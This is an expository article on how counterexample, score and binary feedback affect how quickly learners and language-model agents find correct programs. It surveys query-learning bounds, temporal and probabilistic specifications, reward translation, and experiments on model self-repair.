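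Long counterexamples take longer to process. According to *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025), L\*'s running time depends on the length of the longest counterexample, but if the verifier always returns a minimal one, it depends only on the size of the target. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (Isberner and Steffen, 2014) describes a method by Rivest and Schapire that uses binary search to find the useful ending of a counterexample of length $m$, with about $\log m$ membership queries.

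*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) defines the same two queries for learners built on language models. A coding agent would make a membership query by choosing an input and asking for the correct output. Most feedback loops for coding agents provide only a failing case chosen by the verifier, so Angluin's bound does not apply to them.

### Being told "wrong" and being told the right answer

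When there are only two possible outputs, knowing that one is wrong reveals that the other is correct. When there are more than two, it matters whether the verifier also gives the correct output. For example, the faulty `largest` program returned 0 for the list [-3, -1], and a verifier could report that 0 is wrong without giving the correct answer, -1.

Learning theorists have studied how much harder learning becomes when feedback leaves out the right answer in *online classification*. The learner sees one input at a time and picks one of $k$ labels. Depending on the setting, it then receives either the right label or only word of whether its own label was right. They call the second kind *bandit feedback*, after slot machines, which show the payoff only for the arm the player pulled.

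If the labels of different inputs are unrelated, a learner that is shown the right label makes at most one mistake per input. A learner told only whether its guess was right (bandit feedback) may have to try $k-1$ wrong labels first, or about half that on average. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that no candidate space is very much worse than this. If some candidate is always right, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most $8k\log k$, and for some spaces by at least $(k-1)/2$. If no candidate is perfect and the learner aims only to do nearly as well as the best one, the penalty grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$ instead.

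Voting shows where the factor of $k$ comes from. Suppose the learner picks the most popular label among its remaining candidates, which at least $1/k$ of them must have chosen. Hearing "wrong" removes only those candidates, so after $r$ mistakes the number left is at most

$$N\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^r$$

A learner that is told only whether its label is right can make about $k\ln N$ mistakes, where $k$ is the number of labels and $N$ is the number of candidates. If it is shown the right label, each mistake removes at least half of the candidates, however many labels there are, so it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

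Long (2017), in *New Bounds on the Price of Bandit Feedback*, proved that learners that never choose at random cannot avoid the extra $\log k$, since a factor of $k\ln k$ is the best possible for them, up to a constant. Geneson (2021), in *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*, showed that a lemma in Long's proof is false in some cases and repaired the proof. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, showed that randomizing reduces the factor to the order of $k$, which is the best possible for some spaces.

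In classification the learner always knows which input it got wrong, so the comparison is between counterexamples that include the correct output and counterexamples that don't. Braverman and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that submit whole candidates. With a symmetric verifier, leaving out the correct output raises the bound from the order of $d$ rounds to the order of $dk\log k$, and some candidate spaces need that many.

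Feedback that only marks an output right or wrong can require many more rounds than feedback that shows the right output, especially when there are many possible outputs. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives the example of sorting images into more than 10,000 categories, and a program that returns a 32-bit number has over four billion possible outputs for each input. Binary feedback on a whole program is the extreme case. If the task counts as a single input and every possible program as a label, then $k = N$. Seeing the right label ends the search immediately, while feedback of "wrong" leaves $N-1$ programs to try.

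These are worst cases, and they assume that the learner cannot work out the correct output by itself. An agent that has read "return the largest number in the list" needs only the input [-3, -1] to see that the answer should be -1. The extra rounds matter more when the task description is incomplete or the correct output is hard to compute.

### What a score can add

A score can be far more useful than a plain rejection, and sometimes more useful than a counterexample. The number of tests passed out of $m$ has $m+1$ possible values, so it provides at most $\log_2(m+1)$ bits, by the same counting argument Schulman applied to training rewards. For ten tests this is about 3.5 bits, whereas a list of which tests passed could provide up to 10. A learner that receives only scores therefore needs at least $\log_2 N / \log_2(m+1)$ of them to distinguish all $N$ candidates, and how close it gets to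 this minimum depends on what it proposes.

In the sensor task, suppose the verifier runs the program on every reading from 1 to 1,023 and reports only how many it got right. A program with limit $t$ disagrees with the true limit $t^*$ on $|t - t^*|$ readings. If the learner proposes a limit of 1, the number of errors is $t^* - 1$, so it can work out $t^*$ from a single score, which could take ten counterexamples. Proposing 512 would be less useful, because the learner could not tell from the score whether the limit was too high or too low.

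A hidden string of ten bits also has 1,024 candidates. Suppose the score is the number of positions that match. The learner can start with all zeros and flip one bit at a time, keeping each flip that raises the score. It knows the whole string after ten proposals, because the score then determines the last bit. Counterexamples that each identify one wrong position can also take ten rounds.

Scores don't guide the learner toward the single item, because every wrong guess makes exactly two mistakes and so gets the same score. If the learner could propose larger sets, it could flag half of the items, see from the score whether the right one was among them, and finish after ten such proposals.

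The table shows how many rejections the learner may need before it knows the right candidate, assuming it chooses its proposals well and can propose only members of the candidate space.

| Feedback | Sensor limit | Hidden ten-bit string | Single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Score over all inputs | 1 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Least helpful counterexample | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
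| Random counterexample | at most 10 | at most 10 | about 2 on average |

The comparison favors scores in one respect, because it assumes the learner can decode them. To do that, the learner must know the test inputs and calculate, for each candidate, what score its guess would have received if that candidate were the right one. An agent facing hidden tests can't do this exactly, and GRPO doesn't involve this calculation. A learner can use a labelled counterexample without knowing anything about the other tests.

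### Feedback that names the mistake

Xu and colleagues extend this kind of theory to feedback in ordinary language. Their agent chooses an action, reads a message about it, and never sees its reward. To learn anything about the reward, it relies on three assumptions:

1. For any hypothesis about the task, the agent can work out what reward each action would earn if the hypothesis were true.
2. It can tell how well a hypothesis fits a message. Xu and colleagues call this ability a "hypothesis verifier", but it checks the agent's beliefs against the feedback and does not certify that an answer is correct.
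3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well on average as any other.

They measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*. It is the length of the longest series of actions in which each one can still surprise the agent, because two hypotheses that both fit the feedback on the earlier actions predict different rewards for the next. Applied to their task of finding a hidden sequence of reasoning steps, with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options at each, it gives these orders of magnitude:

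| Feedback | Difficulty | With 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full sequence | constant | 1 |

The gap is exponential because feedback that names the first wrong step lets the agent solve one step at a time. The agent still has to try the options for each step, unless the feedback also gives the correct one. Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from rich feedback is never harder than learning from reward by this measure, provided the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

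The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If some action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. After $T$ rounds, the total reward lost by not acting perfectly grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The transfer eluder dimension is not a lower bound on a task's difficulty, because a message that names the best action makes the task trivial even if the dimension is infinite.

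*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) compares two ways a learner can use the same message. Suppose a user has $K$ hidden requirements, drawn from a list of $H$ possible ones, and rejects a film recommendation with "I wanted something from the 90s". If the learner uses the message only to check the requirement it is currently testing, it has to test a number of requirements roughly proportional to $H$. If it can also read off the requirement the message names, that number is roughly proportional to $K/p$, where $p$ is the chance that an informative message reveals a requirement still missing. Each test also takes several rounds, because the learner has to be confident before it adopts a requirement.

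The second bound holds only if the requirements the learner reads off are genuine and every false requirement on the list rules out all of the best answers. These conditions are strong, since a harmless but unnecessary requirement on the list would break the guarantee.

Li and colleagues tested the difference on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three positions. With three colours there were nine possible requirements, and the learner made 9.1 tests on average without names and 3.9 with names. With 20 colours there were 60 possible requirements, and the averages were 50.8 and 18.1. The learner solved only 74% of these larger games without names, against 99% with names. Even with names, the number of tests rose with the number of colours, although $K$ stayed at three. The theorem allows this if $p$ fell as the number of colours grew.

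### When there are infinitely many candidates

A consistent learner can run forever if the candidate space is infinite. Suppose the sensor's limit could be any real number between 0 and 1, and the true limit is one third. The learner proposes the midpoint of the remaining range, and each counterexample cuts that range at least in half. But there are always more numbers between the guess and the true limit, so the verifier can always choose a counterexample that makes the next midpoint wrong too. The error still falls below a thousandth after ten counterexamples, so the endless loop does little harm if a small error is acceptable.

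Random counterexamples no longer guarantee a fixed number of rounds either. Braverman and colleagues consider the single-item task where any positive whole number can be the right item and the verifier draws the number $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. If the right item is very large, it almost never comes up, and the verifier nearly always returns the learner's own guess. So for any number of rounds, some target will probably take longer, even though the Littlestone dimension is 1. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that a bound close to $d$ holds again if the target is also random and the learner's performance is averaged over targets.

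For infinite program spaces, Jha and Seshia study which programs a learner can find at all, without counting rounds. Their learner receives a stream of positive examples as well as counterexamples. It succeeds if it settles on the right program after finitely many steps, even if it can't detect that it has finished. They compare verifiers that return different kinds of counterexample.

Jha and Seshia (2014) prove in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that any target that can be found with minimal counterexamples can also be found with arbitrary ones. They also give an example that shows why one might expect the smallest counterexample to be the most useful. A program must recognise the points in a rectangle with corners at (-1, -1) and (1, 1). If the learner starts by accepting every point, the wrongly accepted points nearest the centre are (0, 2), (0, -2), (2, 0) and (-2, 0), which mark the four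 sides, whereas an arbitrary counterexample could be thousands of units away.

The proof shows how to recover the smallest counterexample from any other. Suppose the candidate is a set of whole numbers and the verifier returns 50 as a counterexample. The smallest wrong number in the set is then at most 50. To find it, the learner submits the numbers in its set in increasing order, each as a separate candidate, until the verifier rejects one. This can take dozens of extra rounds, so the theorem does not rule out that minimal counterexamples are faster. In L\*, they improve the guarantee on running time.

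*History-bounded* counterexamples must be smaller than some positive example that the learner has already seen. Using them is like simulating a system only for as long as its longest known correct run. This restriction can hide every mistake. If each possible target consists of the numbers from 0 up to some limit, every wrong number is larger than every right one, so the verifier never has a counterexample to return. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner could raise its guess until the verifier returned one.

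If the learner has unlimited memory, history-bounded counterexamples are strictly weaker than arbitrary ones. With finite memory, each kind works for some candidate spaces where the other fails. History-bounded counterexamples can help a finite-memory learner recover information it has forgotten. Whether the verifier returns a particular number depends on whether a larger positive example has already appeared, so the learner can submit candidates it knows to be wrong and use the replies to work out what it saw before. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need to do this because it can store every example.

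### Where language models depart from the theory

Most of these bounds assume a consistent learner, and language models that resubmit failed programs are not consistent. They can also identify a requirement correctly and still not meet it. Li and colleagues tested their method on 50 travel-planning requests with two language models. With the small Qwen3-4B, the method correctly identified all the user's requirements in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%. The checks covered the whole plan, so some failures may have had other causes, but the information in the feedback was clearly not the main limit on the smaller model's performance.

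The logarithmic bounds also require proposals that split the remaining candidates well. A language model usually proposes the answer it considers most likely, which may not split them well. Xu and colleagues liken prompting a model with its past attempts to picking one hypothesis that fits the feedback and acting on it. They conjecture that this approach has no general guarantee, because the agent may never explore. In their experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper. But HELiX depends on the model to produce varied hypotheses and judge them fairly, which Xu and colleagues say not all models may be able to do.

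An agent whose context drops its oldest failures is a finite-memory learner and may have to rediscover them. The agent's candidate space is also hard to define. A model could in principle write any program, so $N$ is effectively infinite, but a correct program may be so improbable that the model never writes it in practice.

The same uneven probabilities can let a language model succeed in far fewer rounds than the theory suggests. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, the model needs five attempts on average with binary feedback, no matter how many programs exist. There may also be many correct programs. A counterexample helps such a model by raising the chance that the next attempt is correct, and counting the candidates it rules out does not measure that increase.

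## Which specifications can a concrete counterexample refute?

CEGIS and the query-learning bounds assume that every wrong candidate fails on some single case that the verifier can return. This is true when the specification fixes the right output for each input. But agents must also meet requirements about what happens over time, how separate runs compare, and how often failures occur. Showing that an agent violates one of these requirements can take a set of runs, and sometimes no finite amount of evidence is enough.

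### Failures that a single run can show

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A *property* is a set of such runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A *safety* property forbids something bad. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\sigma_i$ that no continuation $\beta$ can rescue:

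$$\sigma \notin P \implies \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Suppose an office agent must never send anything over the network after reading a private file. A log in which it opens the payroll file and then posts a message shows that it violated this requirement. The wrong answer from the `largest` function is also a safety violation. Safety properties suit counterexample feedback best because finite evidence is enough to establish a violation, and nothing that happens later can overturn it.

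A *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

An example is the requirement that a coding agent eventually answers every request. Suppose the agent edits a file, runs the tests, sees them fail, undoes the edit and starts again. However long the log gets, the agent might still answer at the next step, so the counterexample must be an infinite run. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) note that in a system with finitely many states, this run can always be a path followed by a loop. Here the verifier would report the steps up to the first edit and then the cycle of editing, testing and undoing.

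This is harder with a language model, whose state includes everything in its context. The context grows with each step, so the agent never returns to the same state. A verifier can find a loop only in a simplified model that ignores some of the context, and that loop may be a false counterexample. Developers can instead set a step limit. "Answers within 50 steps" is a safety property, and a 50-step log without an answer refutes it, though the limit also rejects an agent that would have answered at step 51.

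Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For an ordinary program, full correctness means that it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and that it eventually stops (liveness). The rule "work only in the test environment until a reviewer approves" combines a ban on touching the live system before approval with a requirement that approval eventually comes. A finite log can refute the ban but not the requirement.

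### Failures that appear only across runs

Suppose a support agent's replies to one customer must not depend on another customer's private records. The agent answers the same question twice, with a different private record in its database each time, and the answers differ. Either answer could be fine by itself, but together they show that the record affected the reply.

This requirement is a form of *noninterference*, a standard confidentiality policy. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) showed that such policies are not properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has. If $T$ is the set of a system's runs, the system has a property $P$ when $T \subseteq P$. A *hyperproperty* $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of permitted systems, and the system satisfies it when $T \in \mathbf{H}$.

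Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if at most $k$ finite runs are always enough to refute it. Noninterference is 2-safety for deterministic systems. An example with a larger $k$ is the requirement that an agent holding a secret in $k$ pieces not reveal all of them across its runs. Each run might reveal only one piece, so a counterexample needs up to $k$ runs.

A verifier can reduce k-safety to ordinary safety by running $k$ copies of the system side by side and treating their combined states as one state. For the support agent, "the two copies give the same answer" is then a safety property of the pair, so existing tools can check it.

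The feedback message also has to change, because a noninterference failure has no expected output to report. Like an implication in ICE, the pair of runs does not show which run should change. A message with only one of the runs would give the agent almost no information.

A language model's output is also partly random, so two answers can differ even if the private record had no effect. A tester then has to run the model many times with each record and compare how often each answer appears.

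Some hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite set of runs. One version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems requires that for any two runs, a third run exists with the secret inputs of the first and the public behaviour of the second. A tester who never sees the third run cannot conclude that it doesn't exist.

### Failures that are a matter of frequency

Suppose a payments agent must fail in fewer than one run in 1,000. One failed payment does not violate this requirement. The counterexample is a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to too much, as Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe for systems with known transition probabilities. Suppose the agent can fail in three ways:

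- It pays twice after a timeout, with probability 0.0006.
- It misreads the currency, with probability 0.0003.
- It uses an outdated invoice, with probability 0.0002.

The first two add up to 0.0009, which the requirement allows. All three add up to 0.0011, which refutes it.

Han and colleagues find the smallest such set by adding failing runs in order of decreasing probability until their total probability exceeds the bound. They replace each transition probability $p$ with a length of $-\log p$, which turns multiplying probabilities into adding lengths. The most probable run is then the shortest path, so standard route-finding algorithms can find these runs.

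A finite set always exists if the requirement is "at most $p$", but it may not if the requirement is "less than $p$". Suppose that on each try the agent fails with probability 0.0005, tries again with probability 0.5, and otherwise succeeds. Its total probability of failure is

$$0.0005 + 0.00025 + 0.000125 + \dots = 0.001$$

The agent therefore violates the bound "less than 0.001". But the probabilities of any finite set of failing runs add up to less than 0.001, so no such set proves the violation.

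The sets can also be far too large to read. Han and colleagues found that, for a protocol in which identical computers elect a leader, the size of the sets can grow double exponentially with settings such as the number of computers. They compress the sets into *regular expressions*, patterns that can each describe many similar runs. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) note in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that these counterexamples need dedicated algorithms, because ordinary probabilistic checking does not produce them.

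For most agents nobody knows the exact probabilities, so testers estimate them from runs. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 runs meets the requirement, but has about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 test runs. A log of failures is therefore statistical evidence rather than a strict refutation.

### Aims without a pass mark

Some aims, such as making a program faster, a plan cheaper or an explanation clearer, have no point at which the agent has succeeded. A score is the natural feedback for these aims because it can rank any two candidates. The only counterexample to "this is the cheapest plan" is a cheaper plan, and a verifier that could find one would already have done the agent's work.

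A threshold turns such an aim into a requirement that a counterexample can refute. If a support agent must reply within one second, a single slower reply refutes the requirement. The choice of measure also matters. Clarkson and Schneider consider a requirement that the mean response time over all of a system's runs be at most one second. No finite set of slow runs refutes this, because enough quick runs could still bring the mean down. If the limit applies to the longest response in each run, the requirement becomes a safety property.

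However, the limit changes the aim. An agent that usually replies in 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 1.1 fails, while an agent that always takes 0.99 seconds passes, although it is slower on average. The limit also gives the agent no reason to improve once it passes, and it treats a reply that takes 1.1 seconds the same as one that takes a minute. A verifier can restore some of this information by returning the slow request with its response time. The developer still has to choose the limit, and a poorly chosen one may not capture what they wanted.

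### Turning a specification into a reward

Developers who start with a logical specification must translate it into rewards before they can train an agent on them. They often write specifications for behaviour over time in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "eventually reach the goal" can be translated into a reward of 1 on arrival. However, many algorithms maximise a *discounted* sum of rewards, in which a reward of 1 after $t$ steps adds only $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1.

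Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and an agent has two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal but takes 200 steps, so it is worth $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. The risky route takes 10 steps but reaches the goal only half the time, so it is worth about 0.45. The agent learns to take the risky route, although the safe one is certain to meet the specification. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 reverses the ranking, but the risky route would rank first again if the safe route were long enough.

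*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward avoids this problem in every environment, even one that depends on the agent's whole history. The same is true of safety specifications. Some published translations work when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but the threshold depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

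Averaging the reward over the whole run solves the problem for simple goals. If the agent earns 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, its long-run average is 1 when it gets there and 0 when it doesn't, so the expected average equals the probability of success. A similar reward works for "always stay safe".

Scalar reward does not reliably capture the specification "back up the database again and again, forever". An agent that makes one backup a year meets it, but earns little on average if the reward favours frequent backups. An agent that backs up every hour but has a 10% chance of permanently breaking the backup system could earn more. Alur and colleagues prove that no single finite set of reward rules works for this kind of specification in every environment if the rules depend only on whether the required event has happened.

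### Why many temporal goals have no learning guarantee

Even with a perfect translation, an agent must still learn from a limited number of trials. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability. They required the number of trials to depend only on the specification, the desired accuracy and confidence, and the numbers of states and actions, and to grow at most polynomially in all of these except the specification. They proved that such an algorithm exists for an LTL specification if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the specification.

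The proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. Suppose a support agent can send a stuck ticket to queue A or queue B. The ticket usually comes back unchanged, but with a small probability $p$, one queue resolves it and the other closes it for good. The agent does not know which queue does which. The specification is that the ticket is eventually resolved. The probability of success is 1 if the agent always chooses the right queue and 0 if it always chooses the wrong one.

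Until a ticket is resolved or closed, the agent can only guess, and any way of guessing has at least a 50% chance of failing in one of the two environments. The probability that $N$ trials all come back unchanged is at least $(1-p)^N$. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, the agent therefore needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

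For a 10% chance of failure, this is about 1,600 trials if $p$ is one in 1,000, and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. No fixed number of trials is enough for every $p$.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the ticket must be resolved within 50 steps and $p$ is one in a million, even the right queue succeeds only about 0.005% of the time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. If $p$ is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent soon sees the difference in success rates.

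The impossibility result also covers "the ticket is never closed for good", which is a safety property. A short log can refute it, but no number of trials guarantees that the agent learns to satisfy it, because violations can be arbitrarily rare. Alur and colleagues independently prove the same result for safety. They attribute it to the fact that tiny changes in the environment can greatly change the probability of satisfying such specifications. For example, an ordinary test can't distinguish a perfectly safe action from one with a one-in-a-billion risk at each step, but an agent that repeats the safe action forever stays safe with probability 1, while an agent that repeats the risky one stays safe with probability 0.

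Yang and colleagues' theorem also applies when the learner can test any action in any state, as it could in a simulator. But if the learner knows that every possible event has a probability of at least one in 1,000, it can work out how many trials it needs. If it knows all the transition probabilities, it can compute the best policy without any trials.

Neither theorem covers verifiers that return counterexamples, but the ticket example shows when counterexamples would help. If the verifier finds failures only by running the environment, its counterexamples are just more samples, and the lower bound still holds. Counterexamples avoid the lower bound only when they convey knowledge the verifier already had. If the verifier knows how the queues work, it can respond to a proposal to use the wrong queue with a run in which the ticket is closed, and the agent learns the right choice in one round.

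These are worst-case results. Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Alur and colleagues point out that such algorithms often work well in practice, perhaps because real environments have more structure than the theorems assume. The limits also matter little for RLVR on coding tasks, where a checker evaluates each attempt after it ends, but they matter more for agents that must behave well indefinitely.

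### When the verdict is a matter of opinion

Many tasks have no formal checker. Suppose an agent must write a fair summary of a dispute, and a reviewer quotes a sentence and calls it one-sided. The sentence is concrete, but whether it violates the specification is a judgement, and another reviewer may disagree. Replaying the failure, as CEGAR does, would reproduce the sentence without settling that disagreement.

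Disagreement between reviewers is a particular problem for a consistent learner. If one reviewer rejects every summary longer than a page and another rejects every summary that fits on one, no candidate satisfies both. CEGIS would correctly report that these requirements have no solution, but the developer may still want the best compromise. A score, such as the share of reviewers who accept the summary, can express that compromise.

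Developers can make part of the judgement checkable with a list of criteria. A program can verify that the summary quotes both sides and stays under 300 words, and a counterexample to either requirement is beyond dispute. A judge must still decide whether the summary gives each side's strongest argument, and the judge's written critique may be wrong. Feedback can therefore mix counterexamples with debatable opinions, and an agent that treats them all as hard constraints may discard a good summary to satisfy one reviewer's taste.

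## Do language models repair their answers better when told what failed?

An experimenter can measure what a counterexample adds by keeping the verifier fixed and changing only the message it returns. If a model repairs more answers after receiving the failing case than after receiving only "wrong", the failing case helped. Even then, repair may be less effective than *resampling*, in which the model attempts the task again from the original prompt, without seeing the failed answer or any feedback, and the verifier picks out any success.

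### GPT-4 and three levels of detail

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-4. They used 100 instances of each of four tasks and allowed up to 15 rounds per instance. In Game of 24, the model had to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. In Blocksworld, it had to give a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

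An error-free program checked each answer. When an answer failed, the program returned a rejection with no explanation, the first error, or every error. In Blocksworld, for example, the first error is the first impossible move. Each new prompt included all earlier answers and their feedback. The table shows the percentage of instances solved.

| Condition | Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 | Mystery Blocksworld |
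|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Bare rejection | 60 | 38 | 36 | 10 |
| First error | 87 | 37 | 38 | 8 |
| All errors | 83 | 34 | not run | 6 |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 68 | 40 | 28 | 9 |
| Resampling, 25 attempts | 72 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 55 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters much less than earlier work claimed, and that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. Three of the four tasks support them, because a gap of three or four points could easily be chance with 100 instances. But in Blocksworld, naming the first impossible move raised the success rate by 27 points over a bare rejection. That is far too much to be chance, so their remark that the three kinds of feedback made "very little difference" is wrong for that task.

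The resampling results suggest that the extra successes came from problems GPT-4 was unlikely to solve by trying again. If it had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem, 15 independent attempts would solve $1 - 0.6^{15}$ of them, or more than 99.9%. They actually solved 68%, so its chance must have been close to zero on many problems. First-error feedback solved at least 19 problems that 15 fresh attempts missed, and at least 15 that 25 fresh attempts missed. Information about the failure can help most on problems like these, because more guessing does little.

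It is less clear why this happened only in Blocksworld. Problem structure may explain the difference from graph colouring. A plan is a sequence, so the model can start repairing at the first impossible move, much as naming the first wrong step shortens the search in learning theory. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix a clash can create another elsewhere. Structure cannot explain why the message made no detectable difference in Mystery Blocksworld, which has exactly the same structure as Blocksworld. GPT-4 may have been able to use the message only when the words connected with what it already knew about stacking blocks.

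When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it did worse than a single attempt on three of the four tasks and better only in Blocksworld. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. A loop with this checker can discard a correct answer and continue until it ends with a wrong one. GPT-4 was a better judge in Blocksworld, where it rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, and in Game of 24, where the figures were 21% and 10%.

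### A large gain with several possible causes

The planning experiment by Pereira and colleagues is more favourable to counterexamples. In that experiment, the counterexample was a state from which no move lowered the estimated distance to the goal.

In one Blocksworld puzzle, two blocks have to swap places. The model's first function gave the starting state an estimate of 4 and the state after lifting either block an estimate of 5, so no move looked like progress. The counterexample showed the model these numbers, which a count of solved puzzles would not have done. The final function detects that the two blocks obstruct each other and adds 2 to the starting estimate, making it 6, so lifting a block now lowers the estimate to 5.

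The loop needed 3.4 candidates per run on average, while the previous best method always generates 25 independently and keeps the one that solves the most training puzzles. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the loop stops at its first success, and a good function might have appeared among the first few of the 25. Checking also took far less time, at about 11 minutes per type of puzzle against 206 hours of processor time, mostly because the loop abandons a candidate at its first violation.

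The final functions solved 623 of the 900 test puzzles with *hill climbing*, the simple search that gives up when no move lowers the estimate. When Pereira and colleagues replaced the counterexamples with score feedback, hill climbing solved only 412. But in the score prompt they asked for a function that solves more puzzles with *greedy best-first search*, which can try another route when it gets stuck, and never for the property that makes hill climbing work. With greedy best-first search, the functions written with score feedback solved 573.

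Simply asking for the property, without showing a failing state, might therefore account for some or most of the gain. An experiment could test this by defining the property in both prompts and including the failing state in only one. The older method's results also suggest that score feedback contributed little. Its functions, written without feedback, solved 573 puzzles with greedy best-first search and 430 with hill climbing, about as well as the functions written with scores.

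The totals also hide large differences between types of puzzle. The older method, using hill climbing, solved all 90 test puzzles in Blocksworld, while the counterexample loop solved an average of 77. In Miconic, where lifts carry passengers between floors, the older method solved 7 and the counterexample loop solved all 90.

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) reports a gain from detailed feedback that extra attempts alone could explain. The benchmark asks models to construct mathematical objects, such as a matrix with certain properties, and a program checks the result. The model o3-mini averaged 60.5% when it received feedback only on formatting errors, and 66.9% when it also received detailed messages such as "The rank is 5, which is greater than 3". (A later model, GPT-5, reached 82.0% without such messages.) But the messages also gave o3-mini more chances to answer,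 and no comparison gave it the same chances without the messages. Since it failed 39.5% of the time with only formatting feedback, fresh attempts that succeeded on one failure in six would have produced about the same gain.

### Correct feedback against a placebo

A model might improve simply from receiving feedback, just as patients in a medical trial may improve simply from being treated. Experiments can control for this with a kind of placebo, a message of the right kind about the wrong problem. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) did this with proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler either accepts a proof or reports an error. A Lean error identifies a concrete place where the proof breaks, though it is not a counterexample in the sense of a failing input.

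They tested a general model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a smaller specialised one, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on difficult competition problems. For each problem, they took one failed proof and kept it fixed while changing the rest of the prompt. The model then had four independent attempts under each condition. The table shows the number of problems solved at least once.

| Contents of the prompt | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
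|---|---|---|
| Request for a proof (resampling) | 45 | 34 |
| Request, and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and a random wrong error | 26 | 16 |
| The same, with the failed proof and a similar wrong error | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and correct error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
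| Notice and similar wrong error, without the proof | 47 | 32 |

Adding the error message to the failed proof raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40. Errors from other problems helped much less, so Qwen was using the content of the message. But resampling solved 45, so at best the correct error undid the harm from showing the failed proof. Without that proof in the prompt, correct errors worked no better than wrong ones.

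The damage seems to come from copying. Qwen reproduced the failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When Li and Li replaced that proof with a failed proof of a different theorem, these rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%, and most of the lost performance came back. Most of the harm therefore came from seeing the model's own failed answer rather than from having any failed proof in the prompt.

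Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems on which the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. On these, giving Qwen the correct error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. The gain on the other 117 problems was about four percentage points, which could be due to chance. An unknown name or outdated command is easy to replace once the compiler identifies it, whereas a flawed proof strategy may require starting over.

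Longer runs gave similar results. On 11 problems with up to 64 attempts, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when it was given its recent failed proofs with their errors, in about 23% when it was given the proofs alone, and in 62.8% with resampling. With so few problems, the gap between feedback and resampling could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs with or without the errors and in 75.3% with resampling, a gap too large to be due to chance.

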